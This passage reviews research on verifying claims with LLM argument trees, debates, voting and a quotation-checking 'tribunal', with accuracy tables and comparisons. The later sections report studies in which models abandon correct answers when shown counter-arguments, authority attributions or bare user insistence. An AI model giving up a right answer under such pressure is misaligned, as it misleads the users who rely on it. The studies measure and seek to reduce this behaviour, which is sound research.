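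The ART tournament improved on ArgLLM in all three cases, by 2 to 7 points. It beat step-by-step reasoning only when a much stronger model judged the arguments of weaker ones. That comparison favors ART because the direct and step-by-step scores come from the weaker models working alone. On every set of claims, Llama 3.3 70B answering directly was more accurate than any version of ART that used it as a judge. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a large model already reasons well step by step and that extra arguments add noise. They did not test a majority vote.

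Larger trees did not help either. Average accuracy was 69.1% with two arguments on each side, compared with 69.0% with one. Adding a second layer lowered it to 56.3%, on claims where guessing would score 50%, but raised ArgLLM's accuracy by a point. One likely reason is that matches lower in the tree can reverse the result above them. In the example, if the winning argument loses support from below while the losing argument gains it, their strengths can change from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.7.

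### Merging arguments from several models

A single model may miss an objection that another would raise. In *MArgE* (2025), Ng, Jiang and colleagues had three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each build a tree for the same claim. Each model writes up to three arguments about a statement and chooses whether they support or attack it, so it may raise no objections. A program joins the trees, GPT-4o mini scores every argument, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

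| Accuracy, % | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, one layer, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, two layers, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

As with ArgLLM, the largest gain came from scoring the claim itself, which added about 13 points on average. The full system scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-4o mini on misconceptions and 1.0 higher on multi-step questions, but 2.7 lower on medicine. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the medical knowledge to write useful arguments.

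Joining trees makes repeated arguments more likely, and the formula counts each repeat as a new argument. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings, but average accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Repetition may be informative, since an argument that several models produce independently could be more likely to be right.

The calculated verdict was steadier than a model judge's verdict on a debate. When Llama and Phi debated the TruthfulClaim set with GPT-4o mini as judge, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% depending on which model spoke first and which defended the right answer. MArgE with the same two models scored 81.8%. But GPT-4o mini processed about 3,800 input tokens per claim for MArgE with one layer of arguments and 12,400 with two, compared with about 490 for a debate, partly because it scored each argument in a separate prompt.

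### What a person can trace and change

These systems are attractive mainly because a person can find the cause of a verdict and change it. In the museum example, someone who sees the verdict "false" might notice that the unanswered phone proves little, because the museum rarely answers on other days either. Suppose they add this as a rebuttal with a strength of 0.6. The attack falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the combined attack falls from 0.85 to 0.76. The claim's score then rises from 0.475 to 0.52, which changes the verdict to "true".

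Freedman and colleagues proved that when a user raises the strength of an argument for the claim, the claim's score can't fall, and when a user raises the strength of an argument against it, the score can't rise. The same holds for adding arguments, and an attack on an attack counts as an argument for the claim. A user who disputes an ordinary model's answer in conversation has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because of a fallacious attack with a strength of 0.9. Lowering that strength to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

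The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so a person who misjudges an argument can just as easily turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues left testing with people to later work, so their results do not show how often users would correct verdicts or introduce errors. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive version of the method.

The explanation also doesn't show why the model chose a strength such as 0.9, although anyone can check how that number entered the calculation. When code derives a verdict from checked quotations, a reader can look up the source. The problem is greatest in the most accurate versions, which start from the model's confidence in the claim. That number often determines the verdict, and no argument in the tree explains it.

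### Whether the strengths measure truth

The scoring prompt in ArgLLM combines persuasiveness and truth in a single score. ART is similarly ambiguous. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the judge as choosing the more persuasive argument, but they prompt it to choose the one that is stronger with regard to the truth of the statement.

Freedman's results measure fairly directly how well strengths track truth. With one argument on each side and the claim at 0.5, the verdict is "true" only if the support has the higher strength. Accuracy in that version was 5 to 17 points better than guessing, so the strengths contained some information about the truth, but less than the same models' direct answers did.

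Other ways of measuring argument strength have not done better than asking the model for a score. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared asking with three methods that generate several responses and measure how far they agree. Asking was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings. They used small models and ran each test once. They also assumed the point in doubt, that arguments for a wrong verdict will generally be less convincing.

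Scores obtained by prompting a model can also be too similar to be useful. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B gave almost every argument in a short debate a score of about 0.83. When the scores are nearly equal, the verdict depends on the number of arguments on each side.

Freedman, Dejl and other members of the group tested this possibility in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. Qwen3 8B could write any number of arguments. A claim with a final score between one third and two thirds counted as "uncertain". On 750 claims split equally between true, false and uncertain, accuracy was 58.5% with the strengths the model assigned to the arguments and 55.5% with every strength set to 0.5. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the corresponding figures were 40.6% and 40.5%, averaged over the three verdicts. The model's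 strengths added little or nothing to a count of the arguments.

The researchers then trained a scorer on claims with known answers, adjusting the strengths whenever DF-QuAD produced the wrong result. Accuracy rose to 67.7% on the 750 claims, compared with 65.9% for a model they had trained to answer directly. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose to 46.0%, below the best direct model's 48.5%.

This training also made the strengths reflect argument quality less closely, as their correlation with the expected quality order fell from 0.88 to 0.71. When the researchers also trained the scorer to respect that order, the correlation rose to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58.4%. On those claims, the strengths that best reflected argument quality were therefore not the best predictors of truth. AVeriTeC did not show the same trade-off, since accuracy there rose slightly to 46.6%.

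Han and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They had the model give one score for whether an argument was valid and another for whether it actually supported or attacked the statement above it. Accuracy was 78.4% with separate scores and 76.7% with a single combined score.

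## A fact-checking tribunal compared with asking the same model five times

When a verdict is calculated from a tree of arguments, it depends on argument strengths that a model assigns and nobody can look up. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure called a Tribunal, in which every argument must be a quotation from the evidence. Two models look for quotations that bear on a claim, a third decides what each quotation shows, and ordinary code works out the verdict. They compared the Tribunal with a majority vote that used the same evidence at a similar cost.

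### How a hearing works

A hearing begins with a claim and a packet of short passages. One model, the advocate, looks for the strongest case that the passages support. Another, the challenger, looks for counter-evidence, missing qualifications and errors of context, without seeing the advocate's reply. Each model returns a list of findings, and each finding has one or more exact quotations and a label for whether they support or refute the claim.

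Code discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the passage it cites. The auditor, a third model, then reads the remaining quotations alongside the passages without knowing who proposed them or how they were labelled. For each finding, it decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither. Code admits the finding only if the auditor's reading matches the hidden label and the finding passes several further rules, for example on whether two numbers refer to the same period. The verdict follows from the admitted findings:

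- If they all support the claim, it is "supported".
- If they all refute it, it is "refuted".
- If there are some of each, the evidence is "conflicting".
- If there are none, the tribunal abstains.

Suppose the claim is that a museum is open on Mondays. The advocate quotes "Open every day from 10 to 5" as support, and the challenger quotes "The café is closed on Mondays" as a refutation. The auditor decides that the first quotation supports the claim and that the second neither supports nor refutes it, because it is about the café. Code admits only the first quotation, and the verdict is "supported".

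### Why the challenger is not a forced critic

The challenger must look for counter-evidence, but its prompt also includes "Never manufacture an opposing position." It may return findings that support the claim, or an empty list. The advocate may likewise return findings that refute the claim. When a 27-billion-parameter model filled every role, 30 of the 300 hearings produced no findings. A forced critic would have had to write an objection in each of those 30.

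The challenger is not forced to object, so a refuting finding from it is some evidence against the claim, unlike a forced objection. The auditor sees only quotations, not the challenger's reasoning, so a persuasive but false argument has little chance to mislead it. The experiment therefore tests a two-sided search for evidence, and its results may not apply to systems that compel disagreement.

### Results for the 9B model

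Pavlíček and colleagues took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The fact-checkers had found that 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence, and 45 had conflicting evidence. For each claim, every procedure used the same packet of passages, usually eight, and could not search for more. Some passages were questions and answers that human annotators had written about the claim, and the rest came from other claims on related topics.

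The main comparison used the model Qwen 3.5 9B in every role. The single judge read the packet once and chose one of the four verdicts. For the majority vote, the same judge read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time. When the tribunal abstained, that counted as "not enough evidence".

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Change from single judge, in points (95% interval) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
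|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | – | 3,754 | 46 |
| Majority vote of five | 196 | +3.3 (0.3 to 6.7) | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | −7.3 (−12.7 to −2.0) | 17,244 | 111 |
| Single judge, replaced by the tribunal when it decides | 195 | +3.0 (0.0 to 6.0) | about 21,000 | 157 |

The tribunal alone scored 10.7 points below the vote, with an interval of 5.3 to 16.0. When the tribunal's verdicts replaced the single judge's only on claims where the tribunal reached one, the combination got one fewer claim right than the vote, a difference far too small to show that either is better. The combination and the vote both improved on the single judge, but these gains are modest given that reordering the passages changed whether the answer was right on 8% of claims.

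The single judge was wrong on 114 claims, so the study's counts give a repair rate and a damage rate for each procedure:

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts lost | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five | 17 | 7 | 14.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| Tribunal alone | 22 | 44 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 45% |
| Replacement by the tribunal | 16 | 7 | 14.0% | 3.8% | 79% |

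Used alone, the tribunal repaired the most errors but lost far more right verdicts than the other two methods. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the tribunal's raised accuracy because the judge started at 62%, below the break-even point of 79%. At the same rates of repair and loss, replacement would lower the accuracy of a judge that started at 85%. Before the experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues decided that replacement would count as safe only if it lost no more than two of every hundred right verdicts. All six combinations of models they tried exceeded that limit, losing 3.8 to 5.1 per hundred.

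### What abstention cost

The tribunal reached a verdict on 166 claims, abstained on 132 and failed to finish on 2. On the 166 it decided, the tribunal was right 130 times and the single judge was right 121 times. On the 132 abstentions, the judge was right 63 times, while the tribunal was right only on the 34 claims that lacked enough evidence. Compared with the judge, the tribunal gained 9 claims where it decided and lost 29 where it abstained. The judge was also right on both unfinished claims, so the tribunal was right on 22 fewer claims overall.

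The scoring was somewhat unfavourable to the tribunal. The tribunal can return "conflicting" only if the auditor admits findings on both sides, which happened in 2 of the 958 verdicts across all versions. It got none of the 45 conflicting claims right, but the single judge got only 7. Without those claims, the tribunal would still trail the single judge by 164 correct verdicts to 179.

Most abstentions came from strict auditing. The advocate and challenger proposed 388 findings, and code admitted 208. For 129 of the 180 rejected findings, the auditor judged that the quotations neither supported nor refuted the claim. For 27, it judged that they showed the opposite of what the advocate or challenger had proposed. For the other 24, the auditor agreed with the proposed finding, but a rule blocked it.

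One such rule caused an avoidable failure on the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The packet put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the four models refuted the claim when acting as single judges. Every version of the tribunal abstained. In the version with the 27B model in every role, both proposers quoted the three figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. It still abstained because the code required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave no year.

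Abstaining could still be worthwhile if wrong verdicts are costly. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and any undecided claim is worth 0. The vote returned 163 right and 49 wrong verdicts other than "not enough evidence", and the tribunal returned 130 and 36. The tribunal then scores higher only if

130 − 36c > 163 − 49c

which requires c to be above about 2.5. At that level, though, a simpler option does better. A single judge with 27 billion parameters returned 118 right and 28 wrong verdicts, which beats the tribunal whenever c is above 1.5, and it took about as long per claim. On these counts, no value of c makes the tribunal the best choice.

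### The auditor mattered more than the proposers

When the researchers tried different models in each role, the choice of auditor mattered more than the choice of advocate and challenger. Changing the advocate and challenger from the 9B model to the 27B one, with the same auditor, changed whether the result was right on 8% to 10% of claims, about as many as reordering the passages did. Changing the auditor instead did so on 19% to 20% of claims. Even a poor challenger did little harm. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was right on only 99 claims as a single judge, but when it served as challenger, 95% of hearings ended as they did with a Qwen challenger and the same auditor.

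The auditor's tendency to abstain carried over to the tribunal's verdicts. As a single judge, the 27B model was right on 156 claims, 30 fewer than the 9B model, mainly because it answered "not enough evidence" more often. For example, one claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge abstained. Tribunals with a 9B auditor also returned "supported", and those with a larger auditor abstained.

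Choosing an auditor from another developer did not make its errors more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues measured overlap in errors with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two procedures agree on a claim if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of claims by chance. Agreement on 84% would give a κ of 0.5. Qwen 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B had a κ of 0.78 as single judges, while the two sizes of Qwen had 0.52. When both Qwen 27B and Gemma were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims.

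Replacement helped most when the tribunal's errors overlapped least with the judge's. A 27B judge gained 10.0 points from a tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor (κ = 0.34). This brought it to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the 9B judge reached alone with a fraction of the compute. The pattern rests on only six combinations of models and was not among the hypotheses the researchers fixed in advance, so it needs a separate test.

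### With the decisive evidence removed

In a second test, the packets contained only passages written for other claims, so the models were usually expected to withhold a verdict. The single 9B judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B tribunal on 38, a difference that could be chance. With a 27B auditor, the number fell to 25.

When the tribunal checked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the evidence included an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both 9B proposers quoted the passage as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed, and the tribunal declared the claim refuted. The code had confirmed that the quotation was genuine but couldn't detect that the passage was about something else.

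Of the tribunal's 38 verdicts, 28 matched the fact-checkers', perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or because the model already knew the answer. But a checked quotation can make a verdict look better supported than it is. The study did not have people read the findings, so it doesn't show how many of the correct verdicts had valid reasons.

### Why a vote is hard to beat

The tribunal's failure to beat a vote fits earlier work on debates in which models are free to agree. The debate results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked come from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). For both models tested in that paper, a vote on the five opening answers scored higher on average than the best form of debate, with 76.9% against 73.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 72.4% against 69.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Longer debates often did worse. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote, 76% after two rounds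 of debate in which every copy read all the others' answers, and 67% after three.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each debater keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Suppose a debater has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five answers from debaters with the same belief. On average, three of them are right, and the new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 0.6. A particular debate may raise or lower the belief in the right answer, but the expected belief does not change, which makes the process a martingale.

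Voting improves accuracy in this model. If five independent debaters are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

The debaters in the theoretical model count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A counter-argument can therefore help only if its content moves real language models towards right answers more often than away from them. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this could raise accuracy by using the answer key to stop debaters from abandoning right answers. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9% with this intervention, compared with about 71% without it. The intervention is impossible in practice, but it shows how much accuracy debates lose when debaters abandon right answers. A usable rule, which made debaters copy the majority answer 30% of the time, reached 75.8%, still below the vote.

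In Ferreira and colleagues' tests of small models, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, changing 7.6% from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of three different models scored 1.0 point lower when they debated than when the same models voted. Debate's apparent weakness was partly technical, because some transcripts had grown too long for the models' context windows, which left blank final answers. Fixing this in one set of comparisons reduced debate's deficit from 1.8 points to 0.1.

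A few results favour debate slightly. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate narrowly beat voting on average under the same limit on computation, but many wins and losses cancelled out. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate led by 1.3 points at equal computation, within the margin of uncertainty.

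### When the debaters have to disagree

DebateCV, described in *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a forced counter-argument. One debater must defend a claim and another must attack it, whatever the evidence shows. Both read the same evidence and answer each other for up to three rounds. A moderator summarises each round, decides whether to continue, and chooses one of the four verdicts used in the tribunal study.

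Two of the claims show how forcing a debater to disagree can help or distract. The first was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical care for a baby born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted this because parliament had rejected amendments on the subject. The debater assigned to attack the claim pointed out that the Act already required such care, and the moderator correctly refuted the claim. The second claim, which was true, was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The attacking debater argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, 27 October, but the moderator rejected this quibble.

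That moderator had been trained for the task. The test by He and colleagues used 500 AVeriTeC claims, with GPT-4o mini as both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator. The single-model and voting rows in the table also use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Accuracy, % | Evidence collected by people | Evidence retrieved from the web |
|---|---|---|
| One model, step by step | 76.8 | 62.4 |
| Majority vote of three | 78.0 | 63.8 |
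| Debate, untrained moderator | 66.6 | 53.8 |
| One model, trained on AVeriTeC | 80.4 | 70.2 |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.4 | 72.8 |

The untrained moderator often gave a neutral verdict when the evidence was decisive. On retrieved evidence, its false positive rate was 25.0% for "not enough evidence" and 6.3% for "conflicting evidence". He and colleagues suspect that the moderator avoided contradicting either debater. Forced opposition may also have contributed, because it makes even obviously true claims look disputed.

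The untrained moderator did especially badly in long debates. It was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round, 38% after two and 31% after three. Harder claims probably took more rounds, so the extra rounds may not have caused the whole decline.

To train the moderator, He and colleagues ran debates on 3,068 claims with known verdicts. The untrained moderator got 936 wrong. For each of those, GPT-4o explained how the right verdict followed from the debate. They then trained the moderator on all the debates, using its own explanations where it had been right and GPT-4o's where it had been wrong. The two false positive rates fell to 0.4% and 1.1%, and accuracy on retrieved evidence rose by 19 points.

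Most of that improvement came from learning to judge. A single model trained on the same claims scored only 2.6 points below the trained debate on this evidence, 3.0 points below on evidence collected by people, and 5.8 points below on evidence from a second retrieval system. The debate may not account for all of these gaps, since it used several model calls and the single model used one. He and colleagues did not test a vote among trained single models. As in the tribunal, the choice of model to propose the arguments mattered little. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 8B in both debating roles changed accuracy from 72.8% to 72.6%.

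### Small models and fixed evidence

The 9B tribunal's low token use depended on the fixed packets. In two earlier tests of 100 claims each, Pavlíček and colleagues let a 9B tribunal search archived web pages. It used about 95,000 and 103,000 tokens per claim, compared with fewer than 5,000 for a single judge, and failed to finish 11 and 8 hearings. It scored 47 and 36, compared with the judge's 50 and 39. Abstention was common in these tests too, at 31 and 42 claims, so it doesn't depend on having fixed evidence. The tests are weak evidence about accuracy, because answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66 and 60.

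Fixed packets also prevent a challenger from contributing new evidence, so we can infer little from the results about challengers that can search for documents or run tests. The passages were short answers written by annotators, which makes quotations easier to check than they would be on real web pages.

The finding that larger judges did worse is especially uncertain. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompts with the 9B model, and those prompts required evidence for the whole claim. The larger models may have followed that instruction more strictly than the annotators did. All four models, the largest with about 33 billion parameters, also ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off.

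In a limited test of a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, voting still did at least as well as the best debate. Choi and colleagues found that the vote scored 94.3% on school arithmetic and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied at 86.7% on a test of everyday situations. In DebateCV, an untrained moderator did much less harm when GPT-4o filled that role. On the retrieved evidence in the table, the debate scored 65.4%, slightly above GPT-4o's 63.8% alone and 64.4% with a vote. On evidence collected by people, the debate scored 78.8%, below the 81.6% and 81.8% that GPT-4o reached without a debate.

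## How often a counter-argument overturns a correct answer

A forced critic must argue against correct claims as well as wrong ones. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues found that seven models gave up a correct answer at rates from 17.5% to 97.3% after reading an argument for a wrong one.

### Flip rates in seven models

The researchers told a model to make the strongest possible case for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, in exactly one, three, five or ten sentences. The argument had to dismiss the other options and express no doubt. In a fresh session, they asked the same model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, described only as reasoning for another choice, and asked again for the correct answer. No user insisted the model was wrong, so the test separates the effect of an argument from that of social pressure.

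The test used 2,052 questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, with an argument for every wrong option unless the model refused to write one. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3% of requests for an argument, and GPT-5.1 refused 0.1%. The flip rate is the share of challenges after which the model no longer gave the right answer. It measures how often a check makes a correct answer wrong when the model that made the claim also judges the objection.

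| Model | Flip rate, anonymous argument | Flip rate, argument attributed to the model itself | Break-even accuracy if the check repaired every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 85% |

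The last column applies the break-even formula to the anonymous flip rates. Each value is an upper limit because the researchers challenged only correct answers, so they didn't measure how often a challenge corrects a wrong one. GPT-5.1 answered about 89% of the questions correctly, which is above its limit of 81%.

If the check overturns 23.4% of correct answers, a model that starts at 90% accuracy loses about 21 points. Correcting every wrong answer would add back only 10, so accuracy would still fall to about 79%. If the check corrected half the errors, it would have to overturn less than 5.6% of correct answers for accuracy to improve.

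The flip rate probably overstates the effect of the arguments themselves. The experiment had no control in which the model simply saw the question again. In the earlier test by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo changed 11.6% of its correct MMLU answers when it was just shown the question again. The closing question, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?", may also imply that the answer should change. Reasoning modes were off in all seven models, although the prompt allowed them to reason in their visible replies.

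Some of the right answers were also lucky guesses, which are easier to overturn. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four other models all favoured the same wrong answer. On MMLU, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers for that wrong one. The rate was 14.7% for answers they had already kept when one other model disagreed, and 73.4% for the rest.

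### What made an argument more effective

Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average. The same model had also written the anonymous arguments, so only the label differed. *Who Flips?* suggests that the label makes a model more inclined to defer to what it supposedly said before, for the sake of consistency. The increase was largest for Qwen3.5 4B, at 18.7 points, and smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost no correct answers left to flip. A system in which one model argues against its own claims can avoid this increase by not telling the model that it wrote the objection.

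The length of the counter-argument mattered little on average. Flip rates stayed between 47.3% and 50.2% whether the argument had one sentence or ten, though the two smaller Qwen models changed their answers about 10 percentage points more often after ten sentences than after one.

Flip rates also depended much more on which model was challenged than on which model wrote the argument. In tests that paired every model with every other, the first factor explained 76.7% of the variation and the second 12.0%. GPT-5.1 gave up 21.3% of its correct answers when shown its own ten-sentence arguments, but 15.5% when shown those of other models.

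When the researchers picked the argument that had changed the most models' answers for each question, the average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of these arguments, more than any other model. A system that generates many objections and keeps the most persuasive one could therefore overturn more correct answers than a system that generates only one.

Flip rates varied as widely across subjects as across models. Averaged over all seven models, they ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, and eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology or mathematics. A model can test an objection to a calculation by redoing it, but it has no comparable procedure for a disputed moral question.

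### A follow-up objection or a side-by-side comparison

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured how often an objection corrects a wrong answer as well as how often it overturns a correct one, and tested whether the way a system presents the objection affects either rate. Eight models answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets. The researchers then paired a model's answer and reasoning with those of another model that had chosen a different option. In one question, the models had to identify the fallacy a person commits by replying to an argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen." Llama 4 Maverick answered "appeal to indignation". DeepSeek V3 argued for "horse laugh", because the reply ridicules the argument without addressing it.

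In the follow-up version, the model received the rival reasoning after giving its own answer and had to choose again. In the side-by-side version, it received both solutions, with nothing to show which was its own, and had to choose one. The table gives the repair and damage rates and the break-even accuracies calculated from them.

| Model | Follow-up: r | d | Break-even | Side by side: r | d | Break-even |
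|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 23.5% | 68% | 39.7% | 13.4% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.1% | 20.8% | 70% | 39.7% | 16.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 80.3% | 66.5% | 55% | 73.6% | 56.1% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.6% | 26.8% | 63% | 54.5% | 35.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6% | 27.5% | 62% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 80.3% | 53% | 69.7% | 43.4% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.6% | 49.6% | 62% | 55.6% | 25.7% | 68% |
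| Llama 4 Scout | 89.1% | 66.7% | 57% | 71.3% | 35.5% | 67% |

Side-by-side presentation reduced both rates for seven of the eight models. Damages fell by a larger proportion, so those models' break-even accuracy rose. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, adopted the rival answer more often with side-by-side presentation.

The net effect on accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. Half of GPT-4.1's original answers in the test were right, and at that level the follow-up and side-by-side presentations each raise accuracy by about 13 points. At a starting accuracy of 90%, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 16 points with a follow-up and 8 points side by side.

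The rates come only from questions on which models disagreed, which are probably harder than average. Objections to correct answers on easy questions might succeed less often, so a system that challenges every claim could overturn a smaller share of correct answers. The rates are more relevant to a system that starts the check only when two models give different answers. The rival models had also reached their answers on their own, whereas a forced critic may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

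The sampling also inflates the repair rates, because whenever the original answer was wrong, Kim and Khashabi drew the challenger from models that had answered correctly. A real critic can argue for another wrong answer. If it argued for the right option only half the time, GPT-4.1's side-by-side repair rate might fall from 39.7% to about 20%, which would lower the break-even accuracy from 75% to about 60%.

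The side-by-side prompt also told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while the follow-up prompt told it to reply with only a letter. Some of the improvement may have come from that analysis. Either way, a judge should see the claim and counter-claim together in a new session, without being told which is its own, and should examine both before deciding.

### Whether to include the argument

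In the two experiments that compared rival answers with and without an explanation, adding the explanation led models to correct more wrong answers but also to lose more right ones. When the follow-up gave only the rival answer, the models studied by Kim and Khashabi corrected 31.7% of wrong answers and lost 16.4% of right ones on average. With full reasoning, they corrected 66.4% and lost 45.2%. The break-even accuracy fell from about 66% to 60%, because losses grew by a larger factor than corrections.

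The quality of the reasoning had some effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale, successful rebuttals averaged 0.9 points above the original reasoning, and failed ones averaged 2.6 points below it. But a casual, confident assertion was more effective than these rebuttals. When a user said the answer should be a particular option, without giving an argument, the models gave up 75.7% of their right answers and corrected 92.9% of their wrong ones.

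Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested arguments and bare statements with the model's first solution either visible or hidden. The test used Qwen3.5 27B with thinking mode off and 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The objection supported a wrong option when the model's first answer was right, and the correct option when the first answer was wrong.

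| What the model read | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival answer, first solution hidden | 27.6% | 80.2% | 74% |
| Rival answer and argument, first solution hidden | 40.2% | 95.0% | 70% |
| Rival answer, first solution visible | 1.9% | 23.3% | 92% |
| Rival answer and argument, first solution visible | 20.5% | 71.4% | 78% |

Showing the model its first solution made it less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, but the break-even accuracy rose. The effect was about the same when Ni presented the solution as another participant's work, so it did not depend on the model recognising its own answer. When the model faced a false argument, showing only the letter of its first answer protected that answer less than showing the full solution did. A judge therefore needs to see the reasoning behind a claim as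 well as the claim.

Going by these figures, full arguments seem better suited to doubtful claims, where there are many errors to correct, while a bare statement of disagreement may be safer when most claims are right. The 92% limit in the table applies only if the critic names the right answer whenever the first one is wrong, so the limit would be lower in practice. Some of the changes would have happened without any objection. When the first solution was hidden and no objection was given, 5.2% of right answers became wrong and 21.4% of wrong ones were corrected.

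On 300 questions that Qwen otherwise almost never missed, it answered wrongly 67.2% of the time when a false argument came before the question and 40.4% when the argument came after the options. Attributing the argument to a professor or the session's organiser rather than to another participant raised the error rate by about 25 percentage points, and using confident rather than hedged wording raised it by 27. A system can avoid many of these errors by putting the question first and giving the critic no title.

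### Whether reasoning models resist better

Experiments from 2026 suggest that extended reasoning reduces damage when a model can work out the answer itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. On the harder logic puzzles, eight models with reasoning off accepted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not. Many of the changes in the second group would have replaced one wrong answer with another, which counts as neither repair nor damage.

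At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the harder puzzles, and neither accepted the user's answer in any of 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. The user relied on repetition, emotional appeals and fallacies such as appeals to authority, but never argued for the wrong answer by addressing the puzzle itself, as a forced counter-argument would.

Other reasoning models have been much less stable. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged right answers with eight short messages in a row. GPT-5.1 changed to a wrong answer at some point in 6% of conversations (33 of 578). Claude 4.5 did so in 52% (347 of 664) and DeepSeek-R1 in 40% (260 of 643), although they often returned to the right answer later.

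GPT-5.1's rate of 6% is far below its 23.4% in *Who Flips?*, even though the model faced eight challenges instead of one. The difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the questions were different and the short messages gave no argument for a wrong answer.

Whether a model redoes the work when challenged may matter more than how readily it changes its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave models an arithmetic task and then a one-line opinion that the answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated, and it abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and it abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. An overall flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's mistakes.

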